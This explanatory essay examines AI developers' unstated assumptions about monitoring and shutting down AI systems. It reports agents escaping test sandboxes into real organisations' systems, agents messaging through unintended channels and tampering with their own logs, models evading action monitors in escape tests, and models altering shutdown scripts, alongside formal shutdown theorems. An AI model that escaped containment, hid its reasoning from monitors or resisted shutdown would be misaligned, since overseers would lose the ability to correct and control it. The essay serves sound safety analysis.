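# Making AI Developers' Unstated Assumptions About Control Explicit and Checkable

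## Controllability assumptions and why they go unstated

A developer makes a controllability assumption when its plan relies on people being able to notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. The best-known example is "We could always switch it off", and another is "Someone would spot it if the system misbehaved". Developers act on such assumptions every time they train a model, test it or give it to their own staff, but they seldom write them down. Unwritten assumptions are hard to test, and their failure tends to come as a surprise.

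One such surprise came in July 2026 at Anthropic, which had been testing how well its Claude models could break into computer systems. It ran these tests without the safeguards that customers' versions carry. The plan relied on the test machines having no internet connection, but some had one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude used the connection to break into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, knew of the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs.

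### What developers do and how they keep watch

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Staff collect and clean data. They then "pre-train" a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months, and refine it in "post-training", for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, testing as they go. Next they combine the model with other software, such as filters and web access, into a usable product. Finally they deploy it to customers or within the company, and continue to monitor and update it. The stages overlap. A model may already be running commands on the company's machines before any customer has used it, so control has to hold well before release.

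A model that runs commands is an agent, a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent gathers information, takes an action such as opening a web page or running a program, looks at the result and repeats the cycle. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the chain of thought improves the model's performance and gives people or software something to review.

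A monitor is a person or automated system that watches a model's reasoning or actions and raises alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated one, which looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. A controllability assumption can fail because people don't notice a problem, or because they notice it but can't do anything about it.

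### Telling an assumption from a fact, a forecast, a goal and a promise

Company documents mix several kinds of statement that can look alike to outsiders. A technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 contains all of these kinds. It describes a July incident in which the company's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

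OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible on July 25, a fact that can be confirmed from its logs. The claim that attackers will refine groups of offensive agents and turn them on organisations is a forecast. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. This is a goal, so OpenAI could miss it without having said anything false. OpenAI also says it expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, which is a promise about conduct.

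OpenAI's plan relied on the assumption that giving its test agents no direct internet access would keep them off the internet. The incident showed that this was wrong, because the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

A statement becomes an assumption when a plan relies on it, even if it was made as a forecast, a goal or a promise. If a company lets agents work overnight because staff have promised to pause them when an alarm sounds, it is assuming that staff can do so.

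Planners disagree about whether an assumption can also be a fact. US military doctrine, as quoted and criticised in *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011), separates the two. It defines a fact as "information known to be true" and uses assumptions where facts are missing. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, deliberately leaves truth out of its definition. It defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations, however certain it looks. Its example, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", reads like a fact but rests on indirect measurement.

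The RAND definition suits AI control better than the doctrinal one. "The test machines have no internet access" also reads like a fact, and two organisations took it for one. Under the doctrinal definition, nobody would have listed it as an assumption, because nobody thought they had a gap in their knowledge to fill.

### Three ways an assumption stays tacit

A tacit assumption is one that a plan relies on but nobody has written down. It can stay tacit because nobody noticed it, because people hold it but do not say it, or because they said it but never wrote it down.

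Some assumptions go unstated because no one notices them. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions explicitly told Claude that it had no internet access. Everyone seems to have overlooked the underlying assumption that the machines matched the instructions. Anthropic now lists careful validation of every internet access path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Many assumptions of this sort come from familiarity. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* describes how, after a plan succeeds, the organisation forgets what the plan took for granted, and those assumptions become part of standard procedure. They can become impossible to challenge because everybody accepts them. RAND's summary of the book traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

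Asking planners what they are assuming does little to uncover assumptions they don't know they hold. Finding these takes an outsider and a method for working out what the plan implies. Dewar suggests showing a newcomer the planners' own list and presenting it as all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. The newcomer will often add one that had seemed too obvious to mention. Dewar reports that a typical exercise turns up at least one or two hidden assumptions that matter. In late 2000, for example, the head of planning at a manufacturing company was surprised to hear that the company's plans assumed an endless boom, and the market turned soon afterwards. Dewar helped devise the method and many of its applications were confidential, so this is a practitioner's testimony, not a measured success rate.

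People knowingly leave other assumptions unstated. Dewar and colleagues call these "suppressed" and give the example of an Army planning document from the early 1990s, which took for granted that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. The planners can hardly have missed this assumption, but it was awkward for them to raise. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who doubts that anyone on the night shift would really halt an expensive training run might have little to gain by saying so.

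People already know about these assumptions, so more searching will not help. They need a setting where they can speak up with little risk to themselves. Dewar and colleagues recommend reviewing even suppressed assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary, and they want dissenters and sceptics to have a proper channel in the planning process. They take no position on whether the assumptions should become public.

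When people state an assumption aloud but never write it down, they tend to leave out its limits. If someone says "We monitor our agents" in a meeting, each listener will fill in which agents and how closely. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only the "highest risk workloads". OpenAI's technical report says that its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding and not on research workloads, where the incident took place. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap at Anthropic too. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company neither logged that employee's AI use nor covered it with its automated after-the-fact monitoring.

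Limits on what an agent may do can go unstated in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wanted agents in one of its exercises to attack only a simulated network, but it also gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, whose model took two unsanctioned actions during the exercise, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but included no explicit rules for using the open internet. The institute names this omission as a possible contributing cause of the actions.

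The remedy here is almost clerical. The assumption is written down with its scope and someone's name beside it. Marshall proposes a tracking table for military staffs, partly so that key assumptions do not get lost in the rush of carrying out a plan. The table would not help with assumptions that nobody has noticed, and attaching names to entries may make engineers who are already afraid to speak up even less likely to do so.

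### Load-bearing, vulnerable, checkable

Any plan rests on hundreds of assumptions, most of which deserve no attention. In RAND's planning method, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false during the period the plan covers.

Dewar explains the difference between load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions with a dinner for two. The assumption that the other person is free on Friday is load-bearing whoever the guest is, because the dinner can't happen without them. It is also vulnerable on a first date, but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The same distinction applies to AI. The assumption that a chip without power computes nothing is load-bearing for any shutdown plan but not vulnerable at all. The assumption that a test run will finish by morning is vulnerable, but little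 depends on it.

The assumption that Anthropic's test machines were isolated was both load-bearing and vulnerable. It was load-bearing because, as Anthropic writes, running such tests without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Assumptions like this are vulnerable because, as OpenAI warns in its report, computing environments change quickly, and several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. An assumption about containment may therefore become false within weeks of being checked.

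An assumption can also become false because models become more capable, even if nobody changes the machines. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction. That assumption was a reasonable basis for security planning while the attackers were people.

The remaining property, being checkable, concerns wording as much as the world. An assumption is checkable if someone can say beforehand what observation would show it to be false, and can then go and look. Compare:

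> We could always switch it off.

> When a monitor pages the on-call team about an agent on the company's research machines, the team needs at most 30 minutes, at any hour, to halt that agent and every process it has started.

No single event would refute the upper sentence, because after any failure its defender can reply that somebody could still have done something. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump's version, that we "always have something to stop them", and points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. A test could refute the lower sentence. Someone could start a harmless agent at three next Sunday morning, trigger the page and time the response. The lower sentence contains several separate claims, and any of them could prove false.

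The sentence has a time limit similar to the one in OpenAI's rule about pausing, but it describes what staff are able to do rather than what they should do. In August 2026 OpenAI's responders could end the experiments that set off the most severe alerts, but the company was still developing the tools to halt test runs across the whole organisation.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 35% agreed with a vague version of the controllability assumption, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. The gap is wide, but only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and roughly one in ten of the people contacted replied. The statement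 also doesn't specify which AIs it means or how quickly they must stop. A respondent thinking of today's chatbots and another thinking of a far more capable future system could give opposite answers without disagreeing.

### From belief to decision

An unstated assumption becomes useful when someone draws it out, writes it down, tests it, and ties it to a decision. Skipping any step wastes much of the work on the others.

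Unless someone draws out unstated assumptions, a written list will contain only the ones people already knew they were making, and will omit the dangerous one. The assumptions also need to be written down, because colleagues may otherwise agree on a sentence but mean different things by it, and after a failure each can say they never held the version that proved false.

In Anthropic's case, the instructions for every affected run included a claim about internet access, but no one checked it against the machines' actual access.

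The link to a decision is perhaps the easiest to leave out, because by then the intellectual work feels finished. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a Fatal Oversight* gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. The American plan relied heavily on existing Iraqi police and soldiers to keep order after Saddam Hussein fell, and the planners did not discuss a fallback. Decision makers in Washington were slow to react even after the Iraqi government had plainly collapsed.

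In a similar case at OpenAI, around May 26, 2026, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel not meant for that. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not grasp the significance of the messages. OpenAI has since begun to write rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause the work.

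## What "we can shut it down" and "we would notice in time" assume

The two commonest controllability assumptions sound like simple statements that a person either believes or doubts. Each packs several claims together. For people to stop a misbehaving AI system before it does serious harm, seven things have to be true:

1. The developer knows about every running copy. This is false if a copy runs somewhere that nobody has catalogued. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, counts what a full stop would have involved: ChatGPT, several interfaces for programmers, Microsoft's separate services and an unknown number of internal experiments.
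2. Misbehaviour leaves a trace. This is false if the company does not log the activity, if the harmful steps look like ordinary work, or if the system can alter its own records.
3. A monitor flags the trace. This is false if the monitor covers other workloads, as at OpenAI in July 2026, or if it reads the right records and misjudges them.
4. Someone understands the flag. This is false if alerts arrive faster than staff can read them, or if nobody grasps what they mean, as happened with the messages between agents that an OpenAI team saw in May.
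5. Someone with authority decides to stop. This is false if nobody knows who may decide, if that person can't be reached, or if they won't accept the cost of stopping on uncertain evidence.
6. The stop works. This is false if the command halts one process and misses the others it started, or if the system interferes with the command.
7. The system stays off. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, because users had learned to make it post offensive material. A week later, as Second Thoughts recounts, Microsoft switched it back on by accident during testing.

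Of the seven claims, "we would notice in time" covers those about the trace, the monitor and the people who read the monitor's alerts, and "we can shut it down" covers the rest. Testing the off switch checks only one of the seven.

### The timing condition

All seven claims can be true and people can still act too late. They will be in time only if

> time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

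with every clock starting when the misbehaviour starts. The left side depends mostly on the organisation, and the right side on the system and what it can reach. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting with British Foreign Office officials, treats speed and concealment as two versions of one problem. A system that gains power quickly shortens the right side, and one whose gains are hard to see lengthens the left.

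The numbers in this example are invented. An agent begins copying confidential files to an outside server, and the copying will cause serious harm after 90 minutes.

| Minutes | Tuesday, 3 p.m. | Sunday, 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | 20 |
| Understand | 15 | 40 |
| Decide | 10 | 45 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 115 |
| Time to serious harm | 90 | 90 |
| Result | 35 minutes to spare | 25 minutes too late |

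The monitor and the off switch work equally well on Tuesday and Sunday. But on Sunday the company acts too late, because the engineer on call has never seen this kind of alert and the director who can approve a halt is asleep. If the company moves to a newer model that copies files twice as fast, serious harm comes after 45 minutes, and the company is too late on Tuesday as well, even though its procedures haven't changed.

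OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing limits the time for understanding and deciding, but not the time for detection or for carrying out the halt once someone has ordered it.

### Seven links at 95%

Suppose each of the seven claims holds in 95% of incidents and the failures are independent. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.95^7, or about 0.70, so about three incidents in ten would get through even though each claim looks reliable on its own. For all seven to hold in 95% of incidents, each would have to hold in about 99.3%.

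Failures in a real company are seldom independent. Staff shortages over a holiday slow down both understanding and deciding, and a network fault can disable the logs and the halt command together. If each link still holds 95% of the time on average, shared causes like these make the whole chain more likely to hold, because they concentrate the failures in fewer incidents. The chain holds 95% of the time if all seven links always fail together, but only 65% of the time if no two ever do.

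That improvement offers limited reassurance, because the failures may bunch together in the incidents that matter most. In another invented example, the agent is clumsy in nine incidents out of ten, and each link holds 99% of the time. In the tenth, the agent is fast and capable, and each link holds 59% of the time. Each link still holds 95% of the time on average, and the whole chain holds in about 84% of incidents. Against the capable agent, however, the chain holds only about one time in forty. A developer who measured each link on everyday incidents would learn almost nothing about how the chain performs against a capable agent.

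Shared causes of failure also make backups less valuable. Two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss one in 400 if their misses were independent, but they could miss the full 5% if they had the same blind spot. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks built for the purpose, and repeated runs mostly made the same mistakes. Half of the attacks escaped all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of catching an attack, a given attack would have had about one chance in a thousand of escaping all ten.

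The multiplication is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats an incident as a single pass along the chain, but an agent that misbehaves for hours gives a monitor many different things to catch. Missing one alert does little damage if another comes an hour later and serious harm is still a day away.

### What monitors can still read

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on. The model must need to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks. It must write in language people can read, and the text must match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour that appears in the text. Finally, reading the text must add something beyond what watching the agent's actions provides.

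*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such foundations might change. AISI then tracked these foundations in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

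One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. AISI gave models maths problems and did not let them write out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. A chain-of-thought monitor cannot read reasoning that a model does without writing it out.

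Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI, measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Models could do more without written reasoning as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and also after some changes of architecture. Their control over their written reasoning could grow with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up. Developers pre-train models to get better at predicting text, so this part of the problem comes with ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought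 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence that better text prediction makes models harder to monitor, and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures on this.

How much a model's control over its written reasoning matters is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI's post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the weakness as reassuring for safety. By December, 凤凰网 reports, AISI had found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this without being told. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models. A separate monitor read each model's reasoning without its final answer and tried to predict, for example,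 whether a planted hint had influenced the model or whether the model would falsely claim to have finished a task. Whether models with more control were harder to monitor depended on the kind of control and on the test, so a measured rise in control can't be converted into a known loss of monitorability.

In AISI's most concrete test, researchers told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 reports that the 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was also a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The 16% is a better guide to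 how often such an instruction would succeed, but a developer who assumes that a monitor would catch an escape needs the 45% figure, because that assumption matters only once the model is trying to escape.

Tests of a model may also fail to measure what it does elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. An assumption tested under obvious observation may therefore hold only under those conditions.

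Developers can also damage the trace themselves. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought pushes a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would then see an improvement, but part of it would come from the model leaving its intentions out. Developers can apply this pressure without meaning to. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose monitorability, including accidentally letting the chain of thought leak into the material on which the model is graded.

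Leaving the written reasoning ungraded may not fully solve this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer. Training that changes how it writes answers may also change how it writes its reasoning.

The developers have been fairly open about their models becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's admission that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and Google's that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" than before, although its reasoning remains legible. OpenAI released Astra anyway. None of the three leading developers reports on all five of the conditions that Davies and Bearman set out.

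### Whether models resist being shut down

An attempt to stop an AI system can fail because the equipment is inadequate or because the system interferes. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research (2025) tested for interference in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on.

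In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes tampered with the script. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere. Results varied widely by model and wording. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

The main objection is that the instructions were ambiguous, because they didn't say whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown came first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main job. When they specified that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's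 o3 and o4-mini.

This is a good objection to the idea that the models wanted to survive. It is a weaker defence of the assumption that a stop will work, since that assumption fails whenever a model doesn't stop, whatever its reasons. The defence also requires somebody to have stated the priority clearly in every set of instructions the system runs under. AISI's missing rules for the open internet show how easily an organisation can leave out an instruction like this. The models in these experiments are more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

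### Thornley's theorems

The experiments cover particular models in a particular situation. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which agents would leave their own shutdown button alone, and proves three theorems about agents that can influence the button. The theorems don't apply to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, because it has no information that people could switch it off and no way to stop them.

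At a given moment, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Let *g* be the agent's estimate of the chance of a press if it leaves the button alone. Trying to prevent a press lowers that chance to *f*, and trying to cause one raises it to *h*, so *f* < *g* < *h*. Let P be the future the agent expects if the button is pressed, and U the future it expects if it isn't. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets P with probability *g* and U with probability 1 − *g*. If it tries to prevent a press, those probabilities become *f* and 1 − *f*.

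Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause it. The theorem has six premises:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available (Option Set Independence).
- It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly (Backward Induction).
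- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).
- Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
- If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z (Transitivity).
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one (Better Chances).

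The core of the proof is that preventing moves some probability from P to U, so by Better Chances an agent that prefers U will prefer preventing.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that few useful agents are like this. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If an agent that meets these conditions is indifferent between X and Y, then it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X.

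Thornley's example is an agent built to discover facts, which prefers more facts to fewer. It has six possible short lives, in which it finds from zero to five facts before shutdown, and six possible long lives with the same range. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. This means it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long life, and in each of those it has a reason to influence when shutdown comes.

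The Third Theorem shows why an agent might interfere with the shutdown button even if doing so takes time or effort. It assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the button is pressed, that Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence hold, and that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose the agent prefers finding three facts today and eight tomorrow to finding five on both days, and prefers five on both days to five today followed by shutdown. By Transitivity, it prefers three today and eight tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown, so it will give up two facts today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. An agent that prefers shutdown will likewise give up facts to bring it about. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

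The theorems make the shutdown assumption more exact. Anyone who relies on a capable agent to leave the button alone is assuming that the agent violates at least one of the theorems' premises, and can be asked which one. The theorems do not show that any existing model will try to control its off switch, since a language model may lack the stable and complete preferences they require. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes the related point that a goal written into a prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's output.

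Thornley considers the candidates and finds none that is clearly both feasible and helpful. Developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, but he doubts they could become confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Another researcher has proposed adjusting an agent's goals so that it is always indifferent to the button. This would violate Option Set Independence, but critics have found several ways such agents still fail. Thornley is exploring agents that violate Completeness, so that they have no preference between some short lives and some long ones.

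Conitzer proposes giving an AI system shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its fallback. The developer would place the off switch where only a dangerously capable system could reach it, so a system that became that capable would switch itself off. Conitzer admits that the proposal still relies on people. After such a shutdown, they might restart the system with the switch a little further out of reach, and repeat this until the safeguard no longer worked.

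### Reluctance to press the button

An obedient system stops only if someone tells it to. Conitzer notes that plans that rely on shutdown need people to judge correctly when to shut an AI system down and then to do it, even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

Second Thoughts argues that decision-makers often won't act. Identifiable people, such as customers, shareholders and employees with shares, lose out when a company stops, and they complain at once. The benefit, a smaller chance of an uncertain disaster, is spread across everyone. The decision-maker also gets no proof that stopping was right. If NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the cold was dangerous. Decision-makers can also nearly always justify waiting for slightly better information. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket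 on the launch pad while managers studied the forecast, and by the time the hurricane was certain, it was too late to move the rocket indoors. Reluctance makes the timing condition harder to meet because it lengthens the time to decide, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.

The essay's central example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him under pressure from staff and investors. A reader of the essay disagreed with its interpretation, arguing that the board had support at first and lost it when people concluded that it had no good reason for the dismissal. On this view, switching off an AI system would also work if those who did it could show why. Both readings lead to much the same advice, that anyone who may have to stop a system needs criteria that others have accepted beforehand, because it is hard to start persuading them in an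 emergency.

An AI system becomes harder to shut down as more people depend on it. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that the first practical obstacles will come from people who rely on AI systems for income or emotional support, and only later from systems that defend themselves. Engineers add another obstacle, for good reasons, by designing large services to keep running when any one machine loses power.

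Both essays argue by analogy and pick cases in which people waited too long. Microsoft, by contrast, switched Tay off within a day. But Tay was an experiment that earned no revenue, and stopping it did Microsoft little harm beyond embarrassment. The argument that companies will be reluctant to shut a system down is strongest when the system brings in much of their revenue, and there is little record of what companies do in that situation.

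### Grounds for optimism

Monitoring has weakened, but much of its usefulness remains. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers it valuable, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. In the tests where Claude Mythos 5.2 did so well, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Large-scale harm probably also takes many steps, though nobody has shown that it must.

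OpenAI's agents have also tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their written reasoning in those cases showed what they were doing. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in falsifying its reasoning.

There may be more time than the example of the copied files suggests. OpenAI estimates, according to Axios, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That would leave ample time to act even if the team took 30 minutes to understand the alert and decide what to do. But OpenAI is judging its own new system against an incident it already understands, and the next agents may act faster or write less down.

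People do sometimes stop. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the three conditions it had set for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the runs and a review of how it designs its tests. AISI made those changes and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. It has no product to withdraw from sale, so the pause probably cost it less than a similar one would cost a company.

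## Assumption-based planning, step by step

Assumption-based planning is a procedure for finding out what an existing plan takes for granted and deciding what to do about it. Dewar and Morlie Levin devised it at RAND in 1987 for US Army planners who had to look 30 years ahead. Those planners had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future and planning for that one. Dewar and colleagues considered this reasonable in a stable period such as the Cold War but dangerous in uncertain times, when no single future is very likely. Their method starts from the plan instead of a forecast:

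1. Find the assumptions. The input is a written plan, and the output is a list of what it takes for granted.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The inputs are the list and a set of plausible changes in the world. The output is a shorter list, with the ways in which each assumption could fail.
3. Set signposts. The output is a set of events or measurements to watch for, with someone to watch for them.
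4. Choose shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for an assumption's failure.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 all start from the output of step 2, so a team can take them in any order.

Suppose a developer plans to use a new coding agent internally for six months before selling it. The developer, the plan and all the numbers are invented:

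> From February to July, 400 engineers will use the agent on the research cluster. It will work overnight and may start copies of itself to handle parts of a task. Engineers will review its code before merging it. A monitor will page the on-call team about suspicious actions, and the team will halt the agent if an alert is serious.

### Finding what nobody wrote down

Plans often describe the expected world in one part and the organisation's actions in another, so it is hard to see which belief supports which action. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed analysed the US Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century. They searched the documents for the word "will", which appeared more than 470 times in the main one, and sorted the results into statements about the world and actions the Army intended to take. Then they tried to link each statement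 about the world to an action with the word "therefore".

An action that matched no statement pointed to an unstated assumption. The Army intended, for example, to develop better ways of preventing its troops from firing on their own side, but gave no reason. The researchers inferred two: that soldiers would find it harder to tell friend from foe when forces were spread more thinly across the battlefield, and that the public would tolerate fewer casualties. A statement that matched no action usually pointed to a decision nobody had made. The concept included a prediction that operations other than war would need a lot of people, but no provision for supplying them.

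Such inferences can be wrong, so the researchers checked theirs with the concept's main author and the office that maintained it. They ended up with 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones.

Planners' choices reveal more about their assumptions than their aspirations do. As Dewar and colleagues point out, an army that plans to "stress offensive operations" could sensibly have stressed defence, so its planners must believe that something about the world favours attack. A plan to produce the highest-quality soldiers reveals very little, because no army would aim for the lowest. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. If a plan depends on long-range weapons and doesn't cover what to do if they fail, the planners are assuming that the weapons will work.

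A plan can also create new assumptions. In an example from Dewar's 2002 book, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its manufacturing. This stretches its finances so far that it depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, and its planners may overlook this dependence in their enthusiasm for the new strategy.

For the coding agent, the developer's planners can go through the actions one at a time and ask what must be true for each to make sense:

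| Planned action | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Engineers review the agent's code before merging it | Reviewers can spot harmful code as fast as the agent writes it |
| The agent works overnight | Enough people are on call at night to deal with the alerts |
| The monitor pages the team about suspicious actions | The monitor sees everything the agent does |
| The team halts the agent if an alert is serious | Every running copy of the model is known and can be stopped within ten minutes |

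The plan doesn't mention a list of copies or a time limit. The ten minutes come from the timing condition. The developer's security staff estimate that a misbehaving copy could do serious harm within 45 minutes. They allow 15 minutes for detection and 15 for understanding the alert and deciding what to do. That leaves 15 minutes for the halt, of which they keep five in reserve.

### Deciding which assumptions deserve attention

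Testing whether an assumption is load-bearing can give surprising results. Dewar and colleagues did not count "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" as load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone. This was surprising because the Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces.

The ten-minute assumption passes easily. If the on-call team couldn't find some of the copies, or needed an hour to stop them, the monitor's alerts would come too late. The developer would have to give up overnight work and probably stop letting the agent start copies of itself.

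When planners judge vulnerability, they tend to drift from what could happen towards what they expect to happen. Dewar and colleagues look for events that would be a change from today, are plausible within the period, and bear on the organisation's plans. To collect such events for the Army, they asked military and policy experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The experts had to work out what the Army's missions were by then, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions. Each expert wrote ten questions, revised them after seeing everyone else's, then ranked them and explained why the answers would matter. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. A question such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman identified a change that the expert thought possible and important.

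The exercise would work for the coding agent with a much shorter sleep. Someone who wakes up at the end of July and wants to know whether the on-call team can still stop every copy might ask:

- Is the model running anywhere other than the research cluster?
- Can a copy keep running after the copy that started it has finished?
- Are there more than 5,000 copies?

Any of three changes would put the ten-minute assumption in doubt, and all three are plausible within six months. A team might rent outside machines to meet a deadline. The agent might start helper copies that keep running after it stops. The number of copies might grow until the halt command can no longer stop them all in time.

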